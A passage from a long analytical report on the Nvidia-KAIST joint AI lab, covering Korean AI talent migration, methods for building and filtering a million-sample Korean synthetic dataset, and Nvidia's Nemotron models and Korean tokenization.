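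Kim's work on social reasoning is more relevant to the agents that the lab plans to build later. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, a method for tracking what the characters in a text believe and want. A model writes several guesses about a character's state of mind. When the character acts, the model gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. If a man opens a cupboard, for example, "he thinks the keys are in there" gains weight over "he thinks the keys are in the car". The model repeats this process with each new action and doesn't need to be given correct answers along the way.

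On four tests of such reasoning, the method clearly improved ordinary language models and beat o3-mini and R1, two reasoning models from early 2025. Both are now old, so the ranking means little for today's systems. The researchers also found that strong results in mathematics and programming did not consistently carry over to social questions, and that their own method was often wrong about characters' goals. A Korean customer-service agent would have the same difficulty whenever a customer did not state the real request.

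Kim's research methods fit the lab's plan well, but his record of work on Korean is a weaker fit. Only one paper listed by his Computation & Cognition Lab has "Korean" in its title. KLUE, published in 2021 with 31 authors, is a set of tests for Korean language models. Kim's co-authors included Kyunghyun Cho, who has since become a prominent critic of Korea's research culture.

### Joint appointments

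In a joint appointment, the two institutions normally agree in writing how to divide the researcher's hours and salary, and which of them owns the results. The arrangement can keep researchers from leaving a university for a company's pay and equipment, but it leaves professors less time for students.

Nvidia has named nobody for such a post. There is no public evidence that Kim holds one, though he looks like the obvious candidate because he came from Nvidia to lead a lab that Nvidia supports. 김 described him in July as an Nvidia researcher about to join KAIST, and Jie gave only his KAIST titles in November. Running a joint lab does not by itself make someone an employee of both partners. If he has kept a position at Nvidia, KAIST should disclose it, since he sets the direction of research that Nvidia pays for.

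### How many researchers Korea loses

Korea loses more AI specialists than it gains, but estimates of the loss vary widely with the counting method. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used data from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, which identified members with AI skills or AI jobs and counted those who changed their country on their profile. In 2024, departures from Korea exceeded arrivals by 0.36 people per 10,000 LinkedIn members.

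That is a small number for a problem that gets so much attention in Korea. However, the measure doesn't distinguish between a leading scientist and a junior programmer. It also relies on LinkedIn, which is less popular in Korea than in the United States, so its Korean members probably include an unusually large share of people interested in working abroad.

Economists at the Bank of Korea, also using online career profiles, estimated in December 2025 that about 11,000 Korean AI workers, or 16 percent of the total, had jobs abroad in 2024. They also estimated that AI skills raised a worker's pay by about 6 percent in Korea and 25 percent in the United States, compared with similar workers in the same country. The gap between Korean and American salaries is larger than these percentages because American pay is higher to begin with. The MLV Lab's 90 million won is about $64,000, and a new research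 scientist at a large American AI company can usually expect more than twice that before shares.

Neither set of figures tracks the graduates of a particular university. To estimate how many students at KAIST's AI school would have left Korea without the joint lab, one would need to know each graduate's first employer and country, and preferably the same information some years later.

### Keeping people or recruiting them

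Korean researchers who have spoken about the problem tend to emphasize ambition over pay. Cho, a KAIST graduate and now a professor at New York University (NYU), spoke at a government symposium in Seoul on July 3, three weeks before the lab was announced. ZDNet Korea reported that he saw defeatism in Korean AI. He argued that whenever the large American companies set a new direction, Koreans looked first for reasons not to compete. Young researchers then felt an unspoken pressure to lower their ambitions, he said, and left for places such as Silicon Valley or New York where they could work on bigger problems.

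Limited access to computing is one good reason for researchers to leave Korea, and the joint lab could remove it. An equal share of the lab's computing would be far more than most doctoral students can get anywhere. Jung Song, the dean of the AI school, told 김 that he wanted excellent researchers to be able to do world-class work in Korea.

Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the same school, gives some reason to doubt that hardware will be enough. He directs the National AI Research Lab, a government-funded consortium of four universities where graduate students work on hard problems alongside professors from abroad. In a November column for ZDNet Korea, he wrote that a country can add computing and data by investing, but that people do not stay without an environment worth their effort. Kim was also arguing for continued support of his own organisation, but his point applies to the joint lab,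 where five-sixths of the stated value is computing.

Cho also thought that researchers should choose their own direction and be free to spend years on problems they might fail to solve. He thought governments and companies could not build a world-class research community by assigning topics from outside. The joint lab only partly meets this condition. Hyunwoo Kim directs the research, but the partners had already chosen agents, the Korean language and Nvidia's own models as its topics.

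A less generous view is that Nvidia uses the programme to recruit. The company helps pay for some of KAIST's strongest students, watches them work during an internship and then hires the ones it likes best. Korean universities would lose future professors this way, and companies such as Naver and LG would lose people they need for their own models. Migration figures would not show these losses if the graduates joined Nvidia in Seoul, because they would count as retained.

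The objection holds only if these people would otherwise have worked for Korean employers. Many of the best would have had American offers anyway, and for them an Nvidia research job in Seoul may be the only realistic alternative to emigrating. They could still teach, start companies or move to a Korean firm later. Time abroad isn't always a loss, either. Kim Kee-eung counts postings to foreign institutes and global companies as part of his students' training, and Hyunwoo Kim returned from such a posting.

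The location of the full-time jobs matters more than anything else in the programme. If they are in Korea, the lab will probably keep some people who would have left, though Korean companies will be somewhat worse off. If most are in the United States, the internships and funded places will mainly recruit people to work there, whatever the partners intended.

### Ten people a year

The AI school probably has a few hundred graduate students. If it has 300, ten funded places would cover about 3 percent of them, or less if some places go to postdoctoral researchers. Other programmes are much larger. InnoCORE-LLM, a Korean research centre for language models with 26 faculty members from six institutions, has advertised 50 postdoctoral positions. Nvidia took more than 2,000 interns from nearly 300 universities in the summer of 2026, according to its blog.

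| Programme | People | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-KAIST joint lab | At least 10 researchers a year | Funding, computing and the chance of an internship |
| NAVER-Intel-KAIST centre, as planned in 2024 | About 100 graduate students and 20 professors | Joint research projects |
| National AI Research Lab | About 200 graduate researchers in 45 groups | Shared research, with 19 professors from abroad |
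| InnoCORE-LLM | 50 postdoctoral positions advertised | Research posts |

The closest comparison is the centre that KAIST announced in 2024 with Naver and Intel, another American chip company. It was to have about ten times as many students as the joint lab's ten funded places. The joint lab offers far more computing per person, and others at KAIST may take part without a funded place. Still, it serves a small elite. Even 50 people over five years would be less than half a percent of the 11,000 whom the Bank of Korea's economists counted abroad.

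Another partnership sends Korean researchers to America. In 2024 the Korean government's institute for funding information technology research agreed with NYU to establish the Global AI Frontier Lab in Brooklyn. Cho leads it with Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. NYU's *Brooklyn-based Joint Research Will Be Led by Prize-Winning AI Researchers* included an open call for researchers from Korea. Korea pays for its researchers to work there, whereas Nvidia pays for them to work in Korea at the KAIST lab. The KAIST lab gives them less reason to move, but they have more contact with foreign colleagues in Brooklyn. Korea could reasonably want both, provided that enough people return.

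### What to count

The most useful measure would be where funded researchers work three years after their funding ends. The lab should count those at Korean universities, Korean companies, Nvidia in Korea, Nvidia abroad and other employers abroad separately, because a single retention rate would count a new professor at KAIST and a new Nvidia employee in Seoul the same way.

Even a high retention rate would prove little without a comparison. The lab will presumably choose strong applicants, who also have the best offers from abroad, so it should compare them with similar graduates of the AI school who did not get a place. The sample will also be small. If 30 of 50 funded researchers stayed in Korea, the usual margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a modest effect.

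These results can't arrive before about 2030, when much of the initial five years will be over. Before then, Nvidia could report how many full-time researchers it has hired through the programme, which country they work in and where they worked before, and KAIST could report how many interns return to finish their doctorates. Previous employers matter because Korea gains a researcher when someone moves to Seoul from an American company, but not when someone moves from Naver. The hires that Nvidia expected by the end of December will be the first test.

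## Building Korean training data

The lab's first project is a set of at least one million Korean training samples, which Hyunwoo Kim promised to release in 2027 without giving a specific date. A sample is one item that a model learns from, such as a document, a conversation or a question with a worked answer. Kim did not specify the mix of sample types.

He put quality ahead of quantity. "Generating the data itself isn't the problem," he told reporters, according to Jie, and he expected filtering and selection to take much more effort. Generating a million drafts takes little computing power, which supports his view. The lab will refine the generated documents to improve accuracy and diversity and reduce duplication. It will use Nemotron models for this, but Kim wants developers of other Korean models to use the results too. He also considers Korea's research capacity more important than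 keeping the data from foreign competitors, EconoTimes reported. The lab will then move on to datasets for particular industries, followed by agents.

Nearly everything public about the plan comes from Jie's report. Neither KAIST nor Nvidia appears to have published a written version, so the details can't be checked against a second account.

### How scarce Korean text is

Kim said Korea has datasets for testing AI models but too little good material for training them, compared with what exists in English and Chinese. He said much of the existing material is translated, and Korean written by AI can sound unnatural.

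The raw figures support him on quantity. Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In mC4, an older collection of this kind, Korean accounts for 26 billion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or 0.4 percent, according to *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024). English has 2.7 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many. A newer collection, FineWeb2, leaves out English. Even so, Korean makes up only 1.27 percent of its documents, against 12.66 percent for Mandarin Chinese and 8.23 percent for Japanese, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model. *FineWeb2* (2025) gives these totals:

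| Language | Documents | Words | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 544 billion | 2,420 GB |
| Japanese | 400 million | 331 billion | 1,500 GB |
| Polish | 152 million | 73 billion | 432 GB |
| Dutch | 147 million | 75 billion | 398 GB |
| Korean | 61 million | 49 billion | 213 GB |

Dutch has more than twice as many documents as Korean, though it has only about half as many speakers as South Korea has people, so population doesn't explain the shortage. One likely reason is that Koreans do much of their writing on blogs, forums and chat services that outside crawlers can't easily copy.

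How much more Chinese text there is than Korean depends on the collection. FineWeb2 has 11 times as many words in Chinese as in Korean, but mC4, which probably captured the Chinese web badly, has only 1.5 times as many tokens. A separate collection of educational Chinese text has about 400 billion tokens, 15 times as many as the Korean part of mC4.

KORMo is an open Korean-English model built mainly at KAIST. Its developers started with 837 billion tokens from public Korean web collections and another 251 billion that they extracted from recent crawls. *KORMo* (2025) reports that they kept 42.5 billion, or 4 percent, after cleaning. The collections overlapped so much that removing duplicates alone cut the Korean text by about 70 percent.

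In August 2026 the science ministry opened 29 datasets from the five teams that had competed to build Korea's national AI models. Korean companies, researchers and students can download them free. 최 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방⋯1.56조 토큰 규모* that they contain about 35.4 million items and 1.56 trillion tokens. That is 60 times as many tokens as the Korean part of mC4, but the total includes video and speech, and the ministry's figures don't separate Korean text from other languages. One company, Upstage, supplied a trillion tokens for the first stage of training but only 500,000 samples for post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. SK Telecom contributed about 10,000 prompts for testing whether a model respects Korean law and social values.

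A week before Kim's briefing, the Korea Electronics Technology Institute released four Korean datasets for both developing and evaluating models, according to *KETI, 한국어 AI 키우고 진단하는 데이터셋 4종 공개* (주, 2026). The datasets cover face-to-face conversation, shopping advice, false answers and ethics.

Kim's point about translation is easier to confirm. *Efficient and Effective Vocabulary Expansion Towards Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes translating two English instruction sets, Orca and UltraFeedback, into Korean for a family of Korean models. Translation is quick and often good enough for mathematics, but it works less well for everyday questions. Advice about American health insurance, for example, is useless in Seoul, even in grammatical Korean. The translator also has to guess how formal the Korean should be.

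Korea seems most short of natural, carefully checked examples for the later stages of training. A million of them would be useful, provided they are better than what developers can already download.

### Choosing the seed facts

The joint lab has not published its method. The closest guides are the methods documented by Nvidia and the KORMo researchers, who work in roughly the same order. They choose starting facts, called seeds, and have a model turn them into text. Then they filter out poor results and duplicates and train a small model to see whether the data helped.

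Seeds keep the output varied. Meyer and Corneil point out in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that a model asked 10,000 times to write a customer's question will produce small variations on a handful of customers. Kim's SODA project avoided this by starting from common-sense facts. Nvidia often starts from personas, short descriptions of imaginary people.

Nvidia released its Korean set, Nemotron-Personas-Korea, in April 2026. The advertised 7 million personas describe one million people in seven ways each, according to Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026). For example, one text covers a person's work, and another covers travel or food.

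Meyer and Corneil describe four steps that Nvidia uses for every country:

1. A program draws five personality scores, each with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and converts them into phrases such as "generally reserved".
2. A statistical model draws the person's age, sex, education, occupation, home region and marital status. It uses the known links between them, because independent draws would give results such as a married three-year-old surgeon.
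3. A language model reads this profile and writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. A second request to a language model turns everything into the finished descriptions.

For Korea, the language model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The statistics came from the national statistics portal, the Supreme Court's records of names, health insurance check-ups and a survey of food habits. They make the data more realistic than a model would be likely to manage alone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* reports that in an extended edition with ten descriptions per person, 21.5 percent of the people have the surname Kim and the most common full name is Kim Young-sook, as in real surveys. Among those aged 80 or over, 73 percent have only primary schooling or none. A model asked to invent a typical Korean would probably write about a young office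 worker in Seoul much more often than about someone in this group.

The dataset's limits are mostly in its details. It includes nobody under 19, so it can't be used to seed a conversation between schoolchildren. The statistical model treats sex, income, education and field of study as separate influences when it assigns a specific occupation. If women with engineering degrees become engineers less often than men with the same degrees, for example, the data would not reflect that pattern. The personality scores also have the same average for everyone, although real personalities tend to change somewhat with age.

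The official statistics supply only basic facts about each fictional person, such as that he is a 58-year-old forklift driver in Ulsan. Gemma generates his hobbies and his opinion of his job, and it may well use clichés. Nvidia's software checks that each record has the right fields in the right format, but this check doesn't detect clichés.

Hugging Face's article, a tutorial for Nvidia's tools, compares a model's answers to a question about flu shots with and without a persona. The model referred to American guidance when it had no persona, but answered in polite Korean and recommended a public health centre when given the persona of a Korean health worker. This is weak evidence that personas work, because the accompanying instructions also told the model to use polite Korean and give guidance on local health centres.

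Kim said that the dataset had about 140,000 downloads and that LG AI Research had used it to develop its K-Exaone 2.5 model. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since the dataset's recommended citation lists him as first author. He did not say how much of K-Exaone's training data came from the personas or whether they improved the model. The download count may include repeated and automated downloads. Meyer and Corneil report that a Japanese model which Nvidia trained partly on persona-based data came first on a Japanese leaderboard. That is encouraging, but a ranking can't isolate the personas' effect from the rest of the model's training.

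Digital Today (2026) reported that some observers see the free personas as part of a package that ties Korean developers to Nvidia's models, software and chips. The dataset itself does little to tie them to Nvidia, because its licence allows use with any model, including LG's, which competes with Nemotron.

### Checking accuracy and quality

Checking documents is harder than generating them because a false document can be fluent. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, or whether a document contradicts its seed, for example by describing a 71-year-old widow's husband as alive. An answer about Korean tenancy law has to be compared with the law itself. A second model can do much of this checking, preferably one from a different family, since a model is likely to overlook its own mistakes.

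Suppose 5 percent of a million drafts contain a serious error, and such a checker catches 90 percent of those but also rejects 5 percent of the good drafts. The remaining 907,500 drafts would include 5,000 bad ones, an error rate of about 0.6 percent. To end up with a million samples, the lab would need 1.1 million drafts, which costs almost nothing extra. Measuring the checker's own error rate requires human readers, who would have to examine roughly 1,500 of the final samples at random to establish that about 1 percent are wrong, give or take half a percentage point.

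An accurate document can still be worthless, so the next filter scores quality. For KORMo, the researchers had a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba grade about 400,000 Korean web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and most got 0. Grading the whole web this way would take too much computing, so they trained a much simpler program to imitate such judgments, using 300,000 good examples and 300,000 bad ones.

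The researchers built four versions of the filter with different examples and trained a small model on the text each one selected. The version they chose used random web pages as bad examples and relied more on text from Korean institutions than on synthetic text for good ones. The two versions with more synthetic text among the good examples did worse on average.

This result is useful but fragile, because it depends on a single test. Among the four versions tested on the most thoroughly deduplicated text, the winner scored 77 percent at judging sentiment against the runner-up's 58, but its average on the other eight tests was slightly lower. Still, the joint lab has good reason to avoid filters trained on synthetic text, because such filters could favour the unnatural Korean that Kim wants to remove.

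### Finding near-duplicates

A million documents make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full. A common shortcut called MinHash gives each document a short signature that a program can compare quickly.

The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The overlap between two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A function then assigns each run a number that is fixed but looks random, and the program keeps the lowest number in each document. Every run in the combined pool is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the two documents have the same lowest number with probability s. Repeating this with 100 functions produces a signature of 100 numbers for each document.

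The program divides the signature into 20 bands of five numbers and flags two documents if they match completely in at least one band. All five numbers in a band match with probability s⁵, which gives:

chance of flagging the pair = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

When a pair overlaps by 80 percent, a single band matches about a third of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 bands matches is 0.9996. That chance falls to 0.80 at 60 percent overlap and 0.19 at 40 percent. The program can then compare only the flagged pairs in full and discard the copies, so a false alarm adds just one extra comparison. More numbers per band would mean fewer false alarms but more missed copies.

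Korean particles attach to nouns, and verb endings change with politeness, so the same sentence in formal and casual speech may not share a single whole word. Comparing short runs of characters would catch more of these pairs than comparing whole words. Neither method reliably finds a story that a model has generated twice in different words, which is a common fault of synthetic text. Finding these repeats requires comparing meanings, usually by converting each document into a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.

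The KORMo researchers filtered repeated text with another method, which keeps a compact record of word sequences it has already seen. They compared a mild setting with a strict one that removed 70 percent of their Korean text. In all four comparisons, a small model trained on the strictly filtered text had a higher average score, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Several individual scores fell, however, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the strict setting was better on every measure. Strict filtering probably helped a little, and even a tie would mean that most of the removed text had been adding nothing.

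### Measuring variety and testing the data

Removing copies doesn't make a collection diverse. A million different complaints about late parcels would pass the duplicate filter. One way to measure variety is to sort the samples into topics and calculate an effective number of topics:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of samples on one topic. If 100 topics have equal shares, the effective number is 100. If one topic takes half the samples and the other 99 split the rest equally, the effective number drops to about 4. The lab could make the same calculation for regions, ages, levels of politeness or types of document, and generate more of whatever is rare.

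None of these figures show whether the data improves a model. To find out, researchers can train one small model on the new data and an identical one on the same amount of ordinary Korean text, then test both on the same questions. The amounts must match because extra training could also cause a difference in scores. Before training, the researchers remove samples that resemble the test questions, because the model that wrote the samples may have been trained on well-known Korean tests and could repeat them.

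The KORMo researchers did a version of this by training a model of about one billion parameters on 4 billion tokens from each of their synthetic Korean datasets in turn. *KORMo* reports that most of these datasets produced better results than ordinary Korean web text, and that the best was an encyclopedia-like collection written by one of OpenAI's open models.

Data that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect of the data. The joint lab has enough computing power to repeat each experiment several times with different random starting points. It should also publish the unsuccessful runs so that other developers can avoid the same mistakes.

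### KORMo

KORMo is the best available test of whether synthetic text can supply most of a model's Korean training data. Researchers at three KAIST labs and Seoul National University of Science and Technology trained the 10.8-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2025. They used about 2.9 trillion tokens, a little over 5 percent of them Korean. About 69 percent of the Korean text was synthetic.

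The researchers produced that text by giving Qwen and OpenAI models good English material, with instructions that varied between datasets. For one dataset they only added an instruction to answer in Korean, for another they first translated the prompts, and for others they used specially written Korean prompts. They also told the models to adapt the content to Korean life, because it would otherwise have reflected the American habits in the English sources.

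Before building the full model, the researchers tested synthetic data in English, where it did at least as well as filtered web text. A model of about one billion parameters averaged 45.7 percent on a set of tests when trained on 60 billion synthetic tokens, and 44.5 percent when trained on the same number of tokens of filtered web text.

The finished model did respectably against others of similar size, before any of them had learned to follow instructions:

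| Model | Training tokens | Korean tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KORMo, 10.8 billion parameters | 2.9 trillion | 58.2% | 64.2% |
| Kakao's Kanana 1.5, 8 billion | 3.2 trillion | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3, 8 billion | 36 trillion | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| Google's Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 trillion | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 49.6% | 62.7% |

KORMo came close to Kanana, which Kakao built for Korean with a similar amount of training. It did better still after instruction training, scoring 8.54 out of 10 on a test of Korean conversation, slightly ahead of every competitor. However, GPT-4o graded the test, and a model may be too generous to text written by other models. All these models are now old, so the comparison is little use for judging today's best systems, but it remains a fair test of the method.

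It did less well on fine distinctions of Korean meaning, scoring 22.9 percent to Kanana's 26.3. It also struggled with long Korean documents, finding a hidden fact 69 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent in English. The researchers suspected several causes, including an imbalance in the synthetic data. One would expect such weaknesses when models that learned mainly from other languages write most of the Korean text.

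The comparison has a large gap because nobody trained an otherwise identical KORMo on the same amount of good Korean written by people. So little of that text is available that doing so was probably impossible. The experiment shows that synthetic text was good enough to train a decent Korean model, but not how much better real text would have been.

### When model output makes a model worse

Kim warned that, without proper filtering, large volumes of synthetic data could hurt a model. The extreme case is model collapse, in which a model trained on other models' output loses abilities or variety in its output.

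Two studies that *KORMo* cites explain when this is likely. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Quality fell over the generations, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10 percent of the original text in each round.

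In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, suppose the first generation has an error of e. If each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error after n generations is n × e. If each also keeps all the earlier data, the error is at most:

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

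After ten generations, the error is 10e if new data replaces the old, but no more than 1.55e if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65e, however long the process continues. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Developers will add the joint lab's samples to existing text, which is the safer approach.

In one failed run, KORMo's researchers took all the synthetic Korean for the second stage of training from one dataset generated by a single Qwen model. Korean scores fell back to the level of early training, and English scores swung between 55 and 63 percent. The researchers blamed the lack of variety in both the generator and its prompts. The successful run used five datasets from several models.

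Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one run. English performance also became unstable, even though about 95 percent of the text in that stage was English and had not changed. A narrow set of Korean samples doesn't obviously account for that, so some other fault in the run may have contributed. Changing the model and the prompts separately would show which mattered.

The joint lab can easily follow this lesson in any case. It plans to use Nemotron models, and having several unrelated models write the samples would reduce the risk that one model's habits dominate. If the lab also labels each sample with the model that wrote it, developers can avoid taking too much from one source. These labels would become more useful if later models train on the lab's data and then write the next dataset.

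### What a million samples can do

If the average sample has 1,000 tokens, a million samples make a billion tokens. That is 0.1 percent of a trillion-token training set, and 0.003 percent of the 36 trillion tokens behind Qwen3. The average length is only an assumption, and existing Korean collections vary widely:

| Collection | Items | Tokens | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean web pages for the 2024 models | 3.2 million | 1.6 billion | 500 |
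| KORMo's Korean reasoning data | 5.8 million | 7.1 billion | 1,220 |
| KORMo's translated reasoning data | 1.1 million | 2.8 billion | 2,570 |
| Extended Korean personas | 1 million | 2.9 billion | 2,900 |

Token counts also depend on the software that splits the text. The 2024 web pages came to 1.6 billion tokens with a vocabulary adapted to Korean but 5.6 billion with the vocabulary of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The lab should therefore also report the amount of text in characters.

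The table also shows that KORMo's two reasoning sets contain almost seven million samples, so a million Korean samples would not be a record. The KORMo researchers have made their data public. For the translated set, they started with 20.66 million English science and engineering problems and kept the 196,000, or about 1 percent, that two Qwen models of different sizes had both answered wrongly and rated as difficult. Other models then translated these problems. A dataset of original rather than translated Korean that passed an equally strict filter would be new.

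A billion tokens makes a much bigger difference in post-training, where developers use far less data. KORMo's instruction-following data has 8 billion tokens, about 3.8 billion of them in Korean. The lab's release would equal an eighth of that total, or about a quarter of the Korean part. By this stage a model can already write Korean, and further training shapes when it uses formal language, how it lays out a solution, and what it asks a customer who has left something out. A few hundred thousand good examples can change this behavior.

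KORMo also offers some indirect evidence that adding data late in training matters. After the main training, the researchers added 158 billion tokens of reasoning examples, about 5 percent of the total, including about 10 billion in Korean. The average on Korean tests rose from 51.1 to 54.1 percent, and the score on Korean medical questions from 68.8 to 77.3. The English examples may have caused part of the gain. The addition was also over 100 times as large as a billion tokens, so the joint lab should not expect as much from its first release alone.

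Kim cautioned that the million samples would not close the gap with English and Chinese. To match the English part of mC4, Korean would need another 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 2,700 releases of a billion tokens each. Quantity is not the only problem. A model writing synthetic text can rearrange what it knows and apply it to new situations, but it can't supply the Korean court rulings, factory manuals or local history that it never read.

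### Data for particular industries

The plan for industry datasets addresses that second problem. *LP Data Pipeline* (2024) sorted one Common Crawl release from early 2024 by subject and counted the usable text in English and Korean:

| Subject | English tokens | Korean tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4.27 billion | 0.24 billion | 18 to 1 |
| Finance | 3.99 billion | 0.20 billion | 20 to 1 |
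| Law | 2.02 billion | 0.06 billion | 34 to 1 |
| Everything else | 46.35 billion | 1.73 billion | 27 to 1 |

The shortage of Korean training data is worst in law, where translation also helps least because each country has its own statutes. A billion tokens of Korean legal text would be about 17 times what this crawl contained, so the same number of samples could help much more in a specialised field than in general Korean.

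The work would be harder, though. Ordinary readers can judge whether a conversation sounds natural, but checking a synthetic contract requires a lawyer. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,500 randomly chosen documents would take 250 hours. The most valuable seeds, such as maintenance records or insurance claims, usually belong to companies, which may refuse to share them or have to remove personal details first.

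Some of this material is already public. The government's August release includes data that the Korean company NC AI built from technical documents in manufacturing and recordings of public complaints, 최 reported. The joint lab could start with that data while it looks for partners. It would do better to choose a field where companies will share their records and experts will check the results, even if another field has a larger shortage of text.

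## Adapting Nemotron to Korean and training agents

In July Nvidia and KAIST presented agents as the joint lab's main subject, but in November Hyunwoo Kim gave priority to Korean data. He also ruled out building another foundation model, but the lab could still adapt an existing one. Neither partner has given a date for a first adapted model or a first agent. Kim has not promised that either will be a Nemotron, which Jie quotes him as calling "just one of the trees in the forest."

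### What Nemotron offers

The current family has three sizes of Nemotron 3 and several newer 3.5 models. Nvidia describes the three sizes in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *엔비디아, '네모트론 3.5 라이트닝' 공개…로컬 AI 생태계 확장* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, covers the release of one of the 3.5 models, Lightning. Another, Bolt, had appeared by October, when Unsloth AI, which converts open models for smaller computers, offered a copy as *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

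| Model | Date of report or release | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | Cheap, fast answers |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Groups of agents, high-volume office work |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | Hard reasoning and long agent tasks |
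| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | Agents that run all the time, even on a PC |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | By October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion | Text and images |

The two columns of parameters differ because of a design called mixture of experts. Many of Ultra's layers contain 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 22 of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of information while doing only about a tenth of the arithmetic its size would suggest.

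Nemotron also mixes two ways of using earlier text. An attention layer compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows as a document gets longer. A Mamba layer carries forward a summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but may lose details. The combination lets Ultra accept up to a million tokens. Before post-training, however, its score on a test of finding and using facts in a text fell from 95 percent at 64,000 tokens to 77 percent at a million.

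Speed is Nemotron's main selling point. Nvidia reports that Ultra produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi-K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, all large open models from China. The comparison somewhat favours Nemotron because Nvidia ran its own model on its own optimised software and the others on a general-purpose program. Part of the gap may therefore come from the software. Still, any real gain in speed helps an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens for each task.

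Ultra's training also gives some support to Kim's decision not to build a foundation model, because a university lab with ten funded researchers would have had trouble recovering from either of the two problems Nvidia ran into. The model's errors suddenly began to rise after about 8 trillion tokens, and again at about 16 trillion. Nvidia traced the first rise to a change that had reduced numerical precision. It never found the cause of the second, but got past it by going back to an earlier version of the model and ending the run early, at 20 trillion tokens.

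### Its Korean and its rivals

Korean is one of 11 languages besides English in Ultra's main training data. For post-training, Nvidia used DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to translate English examples in mathematics, programming and science into Korean, Japanese, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese. Nvidia tested the new translation method on Japanese, and scores improved, but it reports no separate result for Korean.

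The joint lab could fill two gaps in Nemotron's training data. Nvidia translated its safety examples, which teach the model how to handle dangerous requests, into six languages, but not Korean. Its new legal data is almost entirely North American, including Californian regulations, New York ethics opinions and Canadian appeals. Adding that data to a partly trained Nano raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7 percent. Adding Korean statutes and rulings might similarly improve its results on Korean legal tasks.

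The newer models do not necessarily support more languages. Nvidia lists six languages each for Lightning and the larger Bolt, but 34 for a small version, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*. The lab should test a model's Korean before choosing it for its speed. All three models carry OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence that allows modification and commercial use.

Nemotron is a strong open model but not the strongest. Ultra scored 56.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, which placed it third among the seven models in Nvidia's own table. The best scored 67.2. Ultra roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on difficult mathematics (88.6 percent against 88.0) and programming contests (89.0 against 89.8), but was well behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions (26.7 against 34.5). Nvidia also used Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax)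 to write much of Ultra's post-training data, which suggests that its own models were not clearly better.

These comparisons date from June, and the next generation is close. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), a Reuters story on a report by The Information, described Nemotron 4 as an attempt to challenge the top open models. Nvidia (2026) announced on December 1 that the first version, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 and promised the best efficiency in its class. An Ultra version for harder tasks and a Lightning version for cheap routine ones will follow, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026). The lab's million Korean samples are also due in 2027, so it will probably try them on Nemotron 4, which is a good reason not to spend much on adapting Nemotron 3 now.

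### Splitting Korean into tokens

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The split affects the cost of every later step. Take this sentence, which means "The parcel has not arrived yet":

택배가 아직 도착하지 않았습니다.

The Korean sentence "택배가 아직 도착하지 않았습니다." ("The parcel has not arrived yet.") has 14 syllable blocks, three spaces and a full stop. Computers normally store a Korean syllable as three bytes and a space or full stop as one, which makes 46 bytes. A tokenizer with no Korean entries would split the sentence into single bytes, producing 46 tokens. One with common Korean stems and endings could use eight: 택배 (parcel), 가 (the subject marker), 아직 (yet), 도착 (arrival), 하지 (a form of "do"), 않 (not), 았습니다 (a polite past ending) and the full stop. The spaces add no tokens because most tokenizers attach them to the next word.

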